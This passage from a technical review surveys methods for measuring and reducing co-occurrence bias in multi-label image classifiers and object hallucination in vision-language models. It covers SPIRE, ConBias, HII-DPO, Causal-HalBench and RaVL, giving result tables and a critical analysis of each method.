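| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 | 28.1 | 64.8 |

The reproduction supports the main claim on this dataset. Feature splitting raised precision on exclusive cases by about 4 points in both studies and lowered it by only 0.2 points on co-occurring ones. In the reproduction, the tenfold weight and the removal of images raised precision on exclusive cases slightly more, but each lowered it by at least 5 points on co-occurring cases.

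Removing the co-occurring images reduced performance far less in Kim and colleagues' reproduction than in the original study. They started this baseline from a classifier already trained on all the images, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, the original result is weak evidence of how much a classifier needs context.

Results for individual classes also differ widely from the average. In the original results, feature splitting improved 13 of the 20 classes on exclusive cases and worsened seven. Precision rose from 2.8% to 27.0% for skis, from 14.8% to 34.4% for skateboards and from 12.3% to 34.0% for baseball gloves. These three classes, all with "person" as their context, account for about three quarters of the net gain. For cups without a dining table, precision fell from 33.0% to 27.4%. The ski result is uncertain because Kim and colleagues counted only nine test images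 of skis without a person.

Singh and colleagues tested feature splitting on three other datasets. DeepFashion labels clothes with attributes such as "striped", and they measured recall among the classifier's top three guesses. They used Animals with Attributes to test whether a classifier can recognise attributes in ten kinds of animal absent from its training data. They also tested classifiers trained on COCO-Stuff on UnRel, which contains photographs of objects in unusual situations, such as a cat on a skateboard.

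| Test | Original, standard | Original, splitting | Reproduction, standard | Reproduction, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFashion, exclusive | 4.9 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 12.2 |
| DeepFashion, co-occurring | 17.8 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 27.1 |
| Animals, exclusive | 19.4 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 19.2 |
| Animals, co-occurring | 72.2 | 72.8 | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| UnRel, three classes | 42.0 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 49.9 |

The gains on DeepFashion and UnRel remained, but the small gain on Animals with Attributes became a small loss. Simple baselines also performed better than the original comparison suggested. On DeepFashion, the tenfold weight reached 29.5% on exclusive cases and 43.6% on co-occurring ones, far above feature splitting, although it slightly lowered recall across all 250 attributes. On UnRel, removing the co-occurring images gave 48.6%, close to feature splitting.

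Kim and colleagues then tested the components separately. On COCO-Stuff, splitting the features without the extra weight gave 23.6% precision on exclusive cases, and the extra weight without splitting gave 24.0%. Both are close to the standard classifier's result, so the gain depends on using the two together. The size of the reserved part also matters. With 1,792 features in x_o instead of 1,024, precision on exclusive cases dropped to 21.7%. On DeepFashion, every size they tried except 1,024 did worse than the standard classifier, which is hard to explain.

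The overlap penalty also needed adjusting. With the published λ₂ of 0.01, the maps shrank and drifted away from the objects, and precision on exclusive cases was 24.6%. Raising λ₂ to 0.1 increased precision to 26.9%.

The list of biased pairs depends on the classifier that produces it. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search, two of the 20 biased classes changed on COCO-Stuff and ten on DeepFashion. A developer could therefore correct only pairs that matter less for the next version of the model.

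### Editing objects to balance the data

Reweighting a set of 29 ski photographs can't make it more varied. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, introduced SPIRE, which instead creates new examples by adding objects to images or removing objects from them. Their main example is a classifier trained on COCO that finds 86.6% of tennis rackets in images with people but only 41.2% in images without people.

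SPIRE looks for such patterns by erasing one object from images that contain both and counting how often the prediction for the other changes. When people were erased from images with rackets, the racket prediction changed 63% of the time. This comes closer to isolating the person's effect than the ratio of predicted probabilities, which compares different photographs. SPIRE also finds negative patterns, in which one object makes the classifier less likely to detect another. For instance, a classifier might learn that a cat means there is no tie. SPIRE measures every pair of objects, and a human reviewer then decides which of the strongest patterns are spurious.

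To correct a pattern, SPIRE is designed to balance the data so that the context is equally common with and without the target. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with 200 images, half of which contain the target. The last column shows the result of the method that Shetty and colleagues used, which removes one of the two objects at random wherever there is one to remove.

| Image contains | Original | SPIRE | Random removal |
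|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

In an example where people and rackets co-occur, SPIRE keeps the original images and adds 160 edited copies. It removes the person from 40 copies of images with both objects and the racket from another 40. It adds a racket to 40 copies of images with neither object and a person to another 40. Rackets then appear in half the images with people and half the images without them. Removing objects at random instead leaves rackets in 62% of the images with people and 33% of those without.

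Edits leave traces, such as the grey box that covers an erased object. If SPIRE only erased people from images with rackets, every grey box would come with a racket, and the classifier could learn to use the box as a new shortcut. Erasing rackets from an equal number of images prevents this, because a grey box then doesn't indicate whether a racket is present.

This protection isn't available when two objects rarely appear together, because SPIRE then has to add objects to create images with both and erase objects to create images with neither. Every image with an added object contains the target and every image with an erased object lacks it, so the traces of editing predict the label. A similar problem affects tasks such as telling a runway from a street, because erasing a few objects cannot turn one scene into the other.

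In real collections most objects are rare, and full balance would require huge numbers of edited images. SPIRE then relaxes the goal and only makes the target equally likely with and without the context. Suppose 1,000 photographs include 90 with a racket and a person, 10 with a racket only, 400 with a person only and 500 with neither. SPIRE adds δ copies with the person erased and δ copies with the racket erased, and chooses δ so that

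90 / (90 + 400 + δ) = (10 + δ) / (10 + 500 + δ).

The solution is about 83. Before the edits, 18.4% of the photographs with people and 2.0% of those without people contained a racket. Afterwards, both figures are 15.7%. However, 83 of the 93 images of a racket without a person are now edited copies, so the classifier learns what a racket looks like without a person mostly from pictures with a grey box in place of the player. The training set still contains few images of rackets leaning against a wall or lying in a cupboard.

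SPIRE avoids one difficulty that DISC would face in the street scene, because its annotations outline every object and the labels can be updated when the picture is edited. A photograph with its people erased can then become a correct negative example for "person". However, someone must supply those outlines. Editing images to balance one pair of objects also affects other pairs. For example, erasing skiers to balance images of skis with and without people produces more images of backpacks or snow without people.

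Plumb and colleagues measure the result on unedited photographs, so a classifier gains nothing by recognising grey boxes. They define two gaps, which correspond to missed objects and false reports:

- The recall gap is the accuracy on images with both objects minus the accuracy on images with only the target. For rackets it was 45.4 points.
- The hallucination gap is the accuracy on images with neither object minus the accuracy on images with only the context. For rackets it was 0.5 points.

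The hallucination gap is small, but it matters because it applies to many more pictures. Half a percentage point would mean 100 extra false reports in 20,000 photographs of people without rackets.

Plumb and colleagues found SPIRE more effective overall than the earlier methods they tested, including feature splitting, on subsets of COCO with correlations of different strengths. Most of those earlier methods did little to mitigate negative patterns. They report that SPIRE also did better on the full COCO dataset, where it had to correct several patterns at once, and that it improved results on UnRel without further training.

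### Generating rare combinations

Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, introduced ConBias, which searches the dataset itself for rare combinations of a class with one or more concepts and needs no trained classifier to find them. It works in four steps:

1. It draws a graph with a node for every class and every concept, and connects two nodes if they appear in the same image. The weight of the connection is the number of such images.
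2. For each class, it lists the cliques, which are sets of concepts that are all connected to each other and to the class. It keeps those that occur with every class.
3. It counts how many images of each class contain the whole clique. If 300 waterbirds but only 20 landbirds appeared with both a beach and an ocean, the imbalance would be 280.
4. It generates images of the underrepresented class to fill the gap. Stable Diffusion creates a scene with a beach and an ocean, and ConBias places a real landbird in it using the bird's outline.

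The table shows accuracy in per cent. The balanced tests mix common and rare combinations evenly, while the rare tests contain only combinations that break the correlation. ALIA is a rival method that has a language model describe new scenes, and RandAugment applies random transformations to the training images. In COCO-GB, a version of COCO for studying gender bias, the spurious attribute is gender.

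| Method | Waterbirds, balanced | Waterbirds, rare | UrbanCars, balanced | UrbanCars, rare | COCO-GB, balanced | COCO-GB, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 67.1 | 44.9 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 58.5 | 51.9 |
| RandAugment | 73.7 | 60.2 | 76.3 | 46.1 | 55.8 | 50.2 |
| ALIA | 69.6 | 48.2 | 74.0 | 42.5 | 58.7 | 52.4 |
| ConBias | 77.9 | 69.3 | 78.3 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 51.4 |

ConBias clearly helped on the two artificial datasets. On COCO-GB, which consists of natural photographs, it made almost no difference on the balanced test and scored slightly below the standard classifier on rare combinations. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to adding only 260 images, which matched the number ALIA produced. Accuracy rose as they added up to about 1,000 images, then fell. They suggest that too many synthetic images make the training data less like real photographs.

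ConBias's results also depend on how it makes the images. When Chakraborty and colleagues used a model that edits the whole picture, accuracy on rare Waterbirds combinations dropped from 69.3% to 60.5%, probably because the model also altered the birds.

The larger cliques in ConBias's graph contributed less than the background correction. On UrbanCars, images that corrected only the background raised accuracy on rare combinations from 40.4% to 51.9%, and the full ConBias method reached 53.2%. When both the background and the extra object were unusual, accuracy fell by 41.4 points with ConBias but only 38.0 with the background correction alone, so the full method did worse in the case that seems to suit its graph best.

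All three tasks have two classes and one correct label per image. In a multi-label scene, a generated beach might contain people or boats, which would also need labels. The number of cliques can also grow exponentially with graph size, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge, and COCO-Stuff has 171 labels. Because ConBias uses only counts, it may correct an imbalance that has no effect on the classifier.

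### Looking at the whole image and its parts

Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-Label Image Classification via Patching-Based Training*, designed a method for true multi-label data that needs no edited images. They first compared one network trained on all of COCO's classes with separate networks for each class. For the pairs they examined, the shared network found a target more often when its usual companion was present, but it also falsely reported the target more often when only the companion was there. The shared network had evidently learned features that combine the two objects, even though the usual loss treats each label separately.

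They describe this with a causal graph. X is the target, Z the co-occurring object, O the features that reflect both, and Y the prediction for the target:

- X → Y is the direct path from the target to the prediction.
- X → O → Y and Z → O → Y are the paths through the shared features.

The path from Z through O helps when a skateboard is half hidden under its rider, and misleads when the person is only a pedestrian. To keep the benefit and remove the error, Xie and colleagues start from the total direct effect. This is the prediction for the full image minus the prediction with the target masked and the context still present:

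P(Y = 1 | target, context) − P(Y = 1 | target masked, context).

Computing this requires knowing where the target is. They therefore replace the subtraction with a sum, which rewards evidence for the target when its context is masked:

P(Y = 1 | target, context) + λP(Y = 1 | target, context masked).

They present the two forms as equivalent, but the values differ. In the invented street photograph from the previous section, the probability of "skateboard" was 0.95 with both objects, 0.30 with only the person and 0.40 with only the board. The subtraction gives 0.65 and the sum, with λ = 1, gives 1.35. The sum is easier to justify as a practical score than as a measure of causal effect.

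The method cuts the image into equal patches and runs the classifier on each one. For each class, it averages the patch scores, giving more weight to higher scores, and adds the result q, scaled by λ, to the score p for the whole image. The final prediction is σ(p + λq), where σ converts the combined score to a probability.

Suppose a picture shows a baseball glove and no bat. The whole image gets a score of 1.0 for "bat", which alone would mean a probability of 0.73. No patch looks like a bat, so the patch score is −1.5, and adding it lowers the probability to 0.38. If the picture instead shows a small bat that the classifier nearly misses in the whole image, a whole-image score of −0.5 plus a patch score of 2.0 gives a probability of 0.82.

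Patches can be used at test time with an existing classifier, but a classifier trained on whole images makes less confident predictions on patches. Xie and colleagues therefore also trained on both whole images and patches, with a separate final layer for each. On VG-256, a set of photographs with 256 labels, using patches only at test time raised mean average precision from 53.9% to 54.8%, and training with them raised it to 56.2%. On COCO, training with patches raised it from 86.6% to 88.7%. Patch scores alone reached 87.1% on COCO, so enlarging the patches does not explain the whole gain.

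Among pairs of COCO classes that often appear together, patching produced fewer false reports of the target than ordinary training in about 76% of pairs and found more real targets in about 77%. Both comparisons use images in which the context is present, so they don't show whether the classifier can find a target, such as a skateboard, without its usual context. A patch can also contain the context. For example, a patch with skis usually contains the skier's boots.

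### Correcting the model's attention in chest X-rays

Co-occurring labels are common in medicine, where one chest X-ray can show an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive system that lets physicians correct a multi-label classifier. Physicians see a heat map for each condition and outline the region that the classifier should have used. Retraining adds a penalty to the usual loss, equal to the mean squared difference between the heat map and the outline. The outline is a reference independent of the classifier, whereas Singh and colleagues had to anchor their maps to those of a biased classifier.

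Physicians have little time, so the system ranks images by how much they need attention. It can sort them by the classifier's confidence, by how concentrated the heat map is, or by how strongly a condition depends on others. The dependence formula seems to work against its purpose. It gives each co-occurring condition a weight of 1 / (co-occurrence frequency + 0.01), then adds up the shares of the total weight that belong to conditions above a threshold. Suppose a condition appears with a second condition half the time and with a third 1% of the time, and only the second passes the threshold. The weights are about 2 and 50, so the score is 2 / 52, or about 0.04, although the dependence is strong.

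Shi and colleagues tested the penalty on about a tenth of ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays with 14 possible labels. Physicians outlined regions in 100 images chosen for pleural thickening, a rare label on which the classifier often failed. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Measure | Before | Retrained without outlines | Retrained with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 61.3 | 61.3 | 67.5 |
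| Precision | 12.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Recall | 30.6 | 32.0 | 37.5 |

The outlines helped, but choosing images for the rare label also mattered, since outlines on 100 random images gave an AUROC of 63.1%. A precision of 16% means about five in six positive predictions were wrong. The comparison also doesn't separate pleural thickening alone from pleural thickening with other conditions, so the classifier may have learned the rare label better without depending less on other conditions.

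### Ignoring context, using it or balancing it

Removing images in which objects co-occur and penalising overlapping maps both push a classifier to ignore context. Feature splitting and patching let it use context but also train it to work without it. SPIRE and ConBias make context less informative in the training data.

*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) compares ignoring context with using it selectively. In its method, RCOR, a detector proposes boxes and gives each a score w for how likely it is to contain an object. A classifier predicts a class for the crop in each box with confidence p, and RCOR picks the crop with the highest w × p. It compares this product with w₁ × p_full, where w₁ is the highest object score in the image and p_full is the classifier's confidence for the whole image. If the crop's product is higher, RCOR keeps the crop's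 class. Otherwise, it uses the class predicted from the whole image.

When the chosen crop also has the highest object score, the scores cancel out and RCOR takes the more confident of the two predictions. It therefore treats context as reliable whenever context makes the classifier confident, even though the classifier can also be very confident when it relies on a shortcut.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for one family of classifiers. CounterAnimal-Rare shows animals against unusual backgrounds, and Hard ImageNet contains objects strongly associated with their surroundings. Spawrious contains synthetic images of dog breeds, with backgrounds that change between training and testing, and FungiTastic contains photographs of fungi. The researchers trained a separate classifier on crops for Spawrious and FungiTastic.

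| Dataset | Whole image | Crop only | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| CounterAnimal-Rare | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| Spawrious | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |
| FungiTastic | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |

Ignoring context works best on Spawrious, where the background is misleading, and RCOR scores 11 points lower there. It works worst on FungiTastic, where a mushroom's habitat may help identify it. Some of the loss on Hard ImageNet comes from the detector choosing the wrong object, since Janouskova and colleagues got better results when they specified which class it should detect. RCOR returns only one class per image. A multi-label version would have to choose between the crop and the whole image for each label, because a street may be good evidence for a bus but poor evidence for a skateboard.

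Balancing has a different drawback. In the example of 1,000 photographs, a racket was about nine times as likely with a person as without one. A classifier trained on the balanced images learns that a racket is equally likely in both cases. If new photographs resemble the original ones, the classifier will tend to overestimate the chance of a racket when an unclear object appears in a room with no people, and to underestimate it slightly when a person is holding the object.

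Whether worse performance on co-occurring cases is worth accepting depends on how often the target will appear without its context. Suppose the classifier that found 86.6% of rackets with people and 41.2% without them were retrained, and these figures changed to 82% and 60%. It would gain 18.8 points on exclusive cases and lose 4.6 on co-occurring ones, so it would find more rackets overall only if more than about 20% of them appeared without people. The original would probably be better for photographs of matches, and the retrained one for a shop's catalogue of sports equipment.

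## Do the same shortcuts make vision-language models report absent objects?

The classifiers in the previous sections choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model instead answers questions about an image or describes it in free text. Usually, an image encoder, often CLIP or a similar model, turns the image into vectors, a projector converts them into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer piece by piece. When a vision-language model mentions an object that isn't in the image, the error is called object hallucination.

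A model that reports an absent refrigerator because the image shows a kitchen makes the same mistake as a classifier with co-occurrence bias. In a vision-language model, the mistake can come from the image encoder, which may produce similar features for kitchens and refrigerators, or from the language model, which may have learned from text that "refrigerator" often follows "kitchen".

### How often context leads to false reports

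*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) finds and names such cues. For each target, GPT-4 suggests objects or background elements that often appear with it. An object detector then ranks photographs by how confidently it detects each suggested cue. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about the target for the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking. SpurLens reports the cue for which the answers differ most between the top and bottom photographs.

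The table gives the results on COCO, in per cent, averaged over the targets.

| Model | Target found, with cue | Target found, without cue | Absent target reported, with cue | Absent target reported, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

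The models make both errors from the earlier sections. They miss more targets when the cue is absent, and they report absent targets roughly 5 to 23 times as often when the cue is present. LLaVA's strongest cue for "bird" was a bird feeder.

These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because SpurLens starts with 32 suggestions per target and keeps the one with the biggest gap, which may be big partly by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance does not explain them. Each gap also comes from comparing different photographs, so something else in the scene that tends to appear with the cue may be responsible.

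### Visual features or expectations from text?

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, use Bayes' rule to split the odds that a model reports an object into two terms. If x is the text so far and v is the image, then

log [P(present | x, v) / P(absent | x, v)] = log [P(v | present, x) / P(v | absent, x)] + log [P(present | x) / P(absent | x)].

They call the first term visual evidence and the second the language prior. But visual evidence can also contain a shortcut, because the image includes the surroundings. Suppose a model in effect counts the kitchen twice. The words "a tidy kitchen with" favour a refrigerator by 4 to 1, and the look of the room favours it by another 4 to 1. Nothing in the picture resembles a refrigerator, which counts against it by 8 to 1. The odds multiply to 4 × 4 / 8, or 2 to 1, so the model would probably report a refrigerator. Removing either the text's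 contribution or the room's would lower the odds to 1 to 2, so we can't tell from the false report alone which source to correct.

Asking about objects in a blank image shows how often the question alone leads a model to report them. When Hosseini and colleagues asked about COCO objects in completely black images, Qwen2-VL falsely reported them 5.5% of the time, Llama 3.2 4.0% and LLaVA-1.6 never. They also took photographs that contained the target and removed the patches showing it before they reached the encoder. The three models then reported the missing target in 35% to 40% of images with the cue and 15% to 16% of images without it. The question's wording alone therefore explains few of the false reports. But the rates with removed patches are hard to compare with those for ordinary photographs, because the models had not been trained on pictures with holes, and a hole may keep the object's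 shape.

Hosseini and colleagues left out the language model, training simple classifiers on the image encoder's vectors and testing them on Hard ImageNet. The classifiers found the target about 6 percentage points more often with the cue than without it, close to the 5.9-point gap for the whole Qwen2-VL model. Some of this bias may come from the photographs used to train the classifiers, although it persisted when the researchers changed the size and composition of the training set.

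Changing the text while keeping the image the same makes the language model's contribution easier to see. Yang and colleagues covered objects in photographs, then either asked directly whether the object was visible or asked for a detailed description. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered yes to 3.6% of the direct questions, but mentioned the covered object in 47.0% of its descriptions. The encoder received the same picture both times, so it alone cannot explain the difference. The size of the difference is less informative because they had selected images that provoked false descriptions.

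Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tested the effect of wording more directly. Their models had to fill a blank in a caption such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", for a picture in which the women play soccer and some men play volleyball. Text alone suggests volleyball. The researchers also asked simpler questions to find out where the process failed:

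- Is soccer being played?
- Are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball?
- Are the women playing volleyball, or the men soccer?

When four models stuck to the wrong answer suggested by the text, they still recognised the correct activity or object in 64% to 93% of cases, but answered no to the false pairings in only 16% to 30%. Many of these errors therefore also involve binding, since the models find both activities but do not reliably connect them with the right people.

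Even when a model had answered all the simpler questions correctly, it sometimes got the caption wrong, and accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower when the text very strongly favoured a wrong word. Fang and colleagues then reworded captions to weaken that preference without changing what the captions described, for example by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". Such a change could alter the model's answer even though the picture was the same. The researchers selected these examples to show that the effect exists, so the examples do not indicate how common it is.

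For yes-or-no questions, visual context seems to matter most, since models rarely report absent objects when the picture is blank. Text may matter more in long descriptions, where the language model has more of its own writing to build on. The balance may also differ in the strongest models of 2026, which none of these experiments included. Fang and colleagues observed that larger models more often use the picture to override misleading text.

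### Replacing an object with an unlikely one

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, edit photographs to measure how much one object affects answers about others. Suppose a photograph shows a person on skis. The method works as follows:

1. It takes the person as the target and the skis as the context, choosing the context from objects that often appear with the target.
2. It lists objects that rarely appear with skis. Gemini, Google's vision-language model, picks one that would fit the picture, such as a bear.
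3. Gemini describes the scene with the bear in the person's place.
4. A segmentation model outlines the person, the method widens the outline, and an inpainting model fills it according to the description.

After removing poor edits by hand, Xu and colleagues had 1,387 edited images made from 757 photographs. They ask three kinds of question and calculate a measure for each:

- **Contextual accuracy change (CAC):** the fall in accuracy on "Are there skis?" after the edit. The skis are still there, so a fall suggests that the model relied on the person to recognise them.
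- **Absent-object accuracy change (AAC):** the rise in accuracy on questions about something that often accompanies people but is not in the picture, such as a backpack. A rise suggests that the person had been prompting false reports.
- **Counterfactual hallucination rate (CHR):** the share of edited images in which the model fails to report the bear.

The correct answer is yes, so CHR counts missed objects, despite its name. The table gives all three measures in per cent or percentage points. The last column, calculated from the same results, shows how often each model missed the context object in the original photographs.

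| Model | CAC | AAC | CHR | Context missed before edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4 | 17.2 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3 | 11.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 20.9 |
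| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 18.1 |

Every model became worse at finding the context object, but by no more than 8.1 points. Some of that drop may be because the edit damaged the context object. Xu and colleagues used CLIP to check that the edited region looked more like the new object and less like the old one, but this does not test whether the context object was still intact. Replacing the person with another person would be a useful control, because it would involve the same amount of editing but keep the usual combination of objects.

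False reports of absent objects fell by less than 3 points for seven of the nine models. Only Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5 improved much. This measure probably misses a good deal of the bias, because the edit changes one object and leaves the rest of the scene intact. If the edit replaces the oven in a kitchen with a suitcase, the sink and cupboards can still lead a model to report a refrigerator that isn't there.

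Qwen2.5-VL may have a high CHR just because it answers no too often, though Xu and colleagues cite the score as a sign that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations. It missed 30.0% of ordinary objects in unedited photographs (last column), slightly more than the 27.3% of unlikely objects it missed after the edits. InternVL2.5 is a better candidate for a real effect of spurious correlations, since it missed 29.3% of the unlikely objects and 11.1% of the ordinary ones.

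Causal-HalBench measures whether replacing a particular object changes the answer, but it cannot show which part of the model causes the change. Even though the question is the same before and after the edit, the language model may still be the part that associates skis with the person in the picture.

### Training on images that provoke the mistake

Yang and colleagues use their edited images to train models as well as test them. They look for images in which a model keeps mentioning an object that they have covered:

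1. A detector finds an object in a photograph and the method masks it, repeating both steps until the detector no longer finds it.
2. The model under test describes the masked image ten times.
3. If at least five descriptions mention the missing object, the method keeps the image as a hallucination-inducing image (HII).

The Masked-Object-Hallucination (MOH) benchmark contains about 800 images that misled all the models used to select them. Typical errors were reporting sinks in bathrooms, boats on waterfronts and trains on railway tracks. A masked object isn't quite the same as an absent one, because a covered patch beneath a bathroom mirror may well hide a sink. The direct question is therefore only whether the object is visible.

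For training, they made a separate set of HIIs and collected pairs of sentences that the model itself had written about the same image. Both sentences continue the same opening text, but one describes only objects that are there, and the other mentions something absent. The method, HII-DPO, then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. If v′ is the masked image, x is the prompt and preceding text, y⁺ is the accurate sentence and y⁻ is the false one, the loss is

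L = −E log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x, v′) / π₀(y⁺ | x, v′)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x, v′) / π₀(y⁻ | x, v′)] ).

Here π is the probability under the model being trained and π₀ is the probability under the original model. As before, σ gives a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly changes from the original model count. With β = 1, if training doubled the probability of the accurate sentence and halved that of the false one, the difference would be log 4 and the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.22.

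The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. All values are percentages except MM-Vet, which is scored out of 100. The first four rows measure hallucination, so lower is better, and the last four test general abilities. Object HalBench and AMBER measure how often descriptions mention things that aren't in the image. "Random masks" uses the same training method but doesn't check whether the masked images mislead the model. SENTINEL is an earlier method that also trains on pairs of sentences.

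| Test | Original | SENTINEL | Random masks | HII-DPO | SENTINEL with image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | 52.7 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| AMBER | 35.5 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| MOH, direct question | 52.2 | 38.3 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 13.5 |
| MOH, description | 68.6 | 38.8 | 37.2 | 18.8 | 8.6 |
| VQAv2 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
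| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 |
| MM-Vet | 31.0 | 32.6 | 32.8 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

HII-DPO lowers hallucination on every test, with little loss of general ability. Accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images, falls by 0.7 points, while two of the other scores rise. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false mentions in MOH descriptions fall from 47.0% to 17.4%, but the MM-Vet score also falls, from 72.0 to 69.8.

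Random masks account for most of the improvement on Object HalBench and well over half of it on MOH descriptions. Much of HII-DPO's effect therefore comes from teaching the model to mention only what is visible. Selecting the misleading images further reduces false reports of objects that the scene strongly suggests, and the extra gain is largest on MOH, which tests for this error. The training covers many object-scene combinations at once, so it does not target a named cue, although a developer could presumably select only the images for one combination.

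The last column shows another way of adding HIIs to SENTINEL, in which the model learns to give the same description a higher probability with the original photograph than with the masked one. This reduces hallucination the most, but all four general scores are lower than for SENTINEL alone. Yang and colleagues explain that the masked image still matches most of the description, so the loss also penalizes true statements. The model then becomes more cautious and writes less. None of the hallucination scores in the table rewards a model for mentioning objects that are present, so a model could improve them partly by leaving things out.

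### Removing the main directions of text

When retraining isn't possible, a model's image vectors can still be changed while it runs, as Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) do in *When Language Overwrites Vision*. They argue that training pushes these vectors too close to text vectors, so that general patterns of language obscure visual detail.

They collect vectors for a large set of captions and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. They then project the top k components out of each image vector v:

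v′ = v − Σ ((v − m) · k_i) k_i, for i from 1 to k.

Here m is the average caption vector and k_i is the i-th component. Nobody has matched these directions to a concept such as "person".

To test for co-occurrence bias, Saini and colleagues used photographs that contained a dining table but lacked objects that often appear with one, such as a person, a cup or a bottle. The original model often reported the missing objects. Removing the leading components reduced these false reports by more than half on average. The next table shows the wider effects. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about objects, and CHAIR measures how many descriptions mention an absent object.

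| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | After | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (higher is better) | 87.3 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| CHAIR (lower is better) | 35.2 | 29.8 | 52.8 | 45.6 |
| AMBER (lower is better) | 28.6 | 25.1 | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Real objects mentioned | 67.1 | 67.5 | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| MMBench (general ability) | 81.1 | 83.3 | 62.0 | 63.7 |

The gains are much smaller than those from preference training, but the method needs no extra training and almost no extra computation. General ability improves slightly. However, LLaVA's descriptions also leave out more real objects, which may explain some of the reduction in false ones.

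The removed directions seem to encode grammar more than objects. When Saini and colleagues decoded the vectors of single image patches into words, the original model often gave punctuation or words such as "a" and "in". After the removal, similar patches gave "bench", "doorway" and "refrigerator". The method therefore lowers hallucination in general, but it does not break the link between dining tables and cups, and one could not use these components to correct that link alone.

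Saini and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could identify objects more accurately from the altered vectors. Projection can only remove information, so this shows that it made the existing object information easier to extract, which fits their account that language obscures visual detail. They acknowledge that the method assumes the bias lies in a linear subspace, and that this assumption may fail for images unlike the model's usual inputs.

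### Correcting a particular cue

SpurLens gives a developer a named cue, and the simplest correction is to mention that cue in the prompt. Hosseini and colleagues told each model the strongest cue SpurLens had found for the target. When the cue was present, false reports fell from 9.5% to 4.8% for Qwen2-VL, from 12.5% to 9.5% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 11.0% to 10.3% for Llama 3.2. But when the cue was absent, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA missed real targets about 3 percentage points more often. A general instruction to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised false reports for all three models, and nearly doubled them for LLaVA, to 24.6%.

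*RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) uses training to correct a specific cue in models such as CLIP, which do not write answers. It assumes the model has already been fine-tuned on a small, specialised dataset. If most butterflies in that dataset sit on flowers, the model may learn to match flowers with the word "butterfly".

RaVL first divides labelled test images into regions and groups regions with similar vectors. One group might consist of flowers. For each misclassified image, it checks which region best matches the wrong label, and discards groups that rarely contain that region. It then ranks the rest by how much accuracy for each label changes when the group is present:

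gap = w × (accuracy with the feature − accuracy without it), where w = 2 × min(n₁, n₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images with and without the feature. Suppose the model recognises 90% of 60 butterflies with flowers and 50% of 20 without them. The weight is 2 × 20 / 80 = 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.20. The weight reduces differences that depend on a few images. RaVL adds up the absolute gaps for all labels.

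In the second stage, RaVL trains the model again with a loss that pushes flower regions away from "butterfly" and pulls the other regions of a butterfly picture towards it. RaVL does not try to erase flowers from the representation, so the model can still match a flower with the word "flower", which makes RaVL better suited to images with several labels than methods that delete a concept. RaVL does not name the group of flower regions, but a person can look at the regions and name it.

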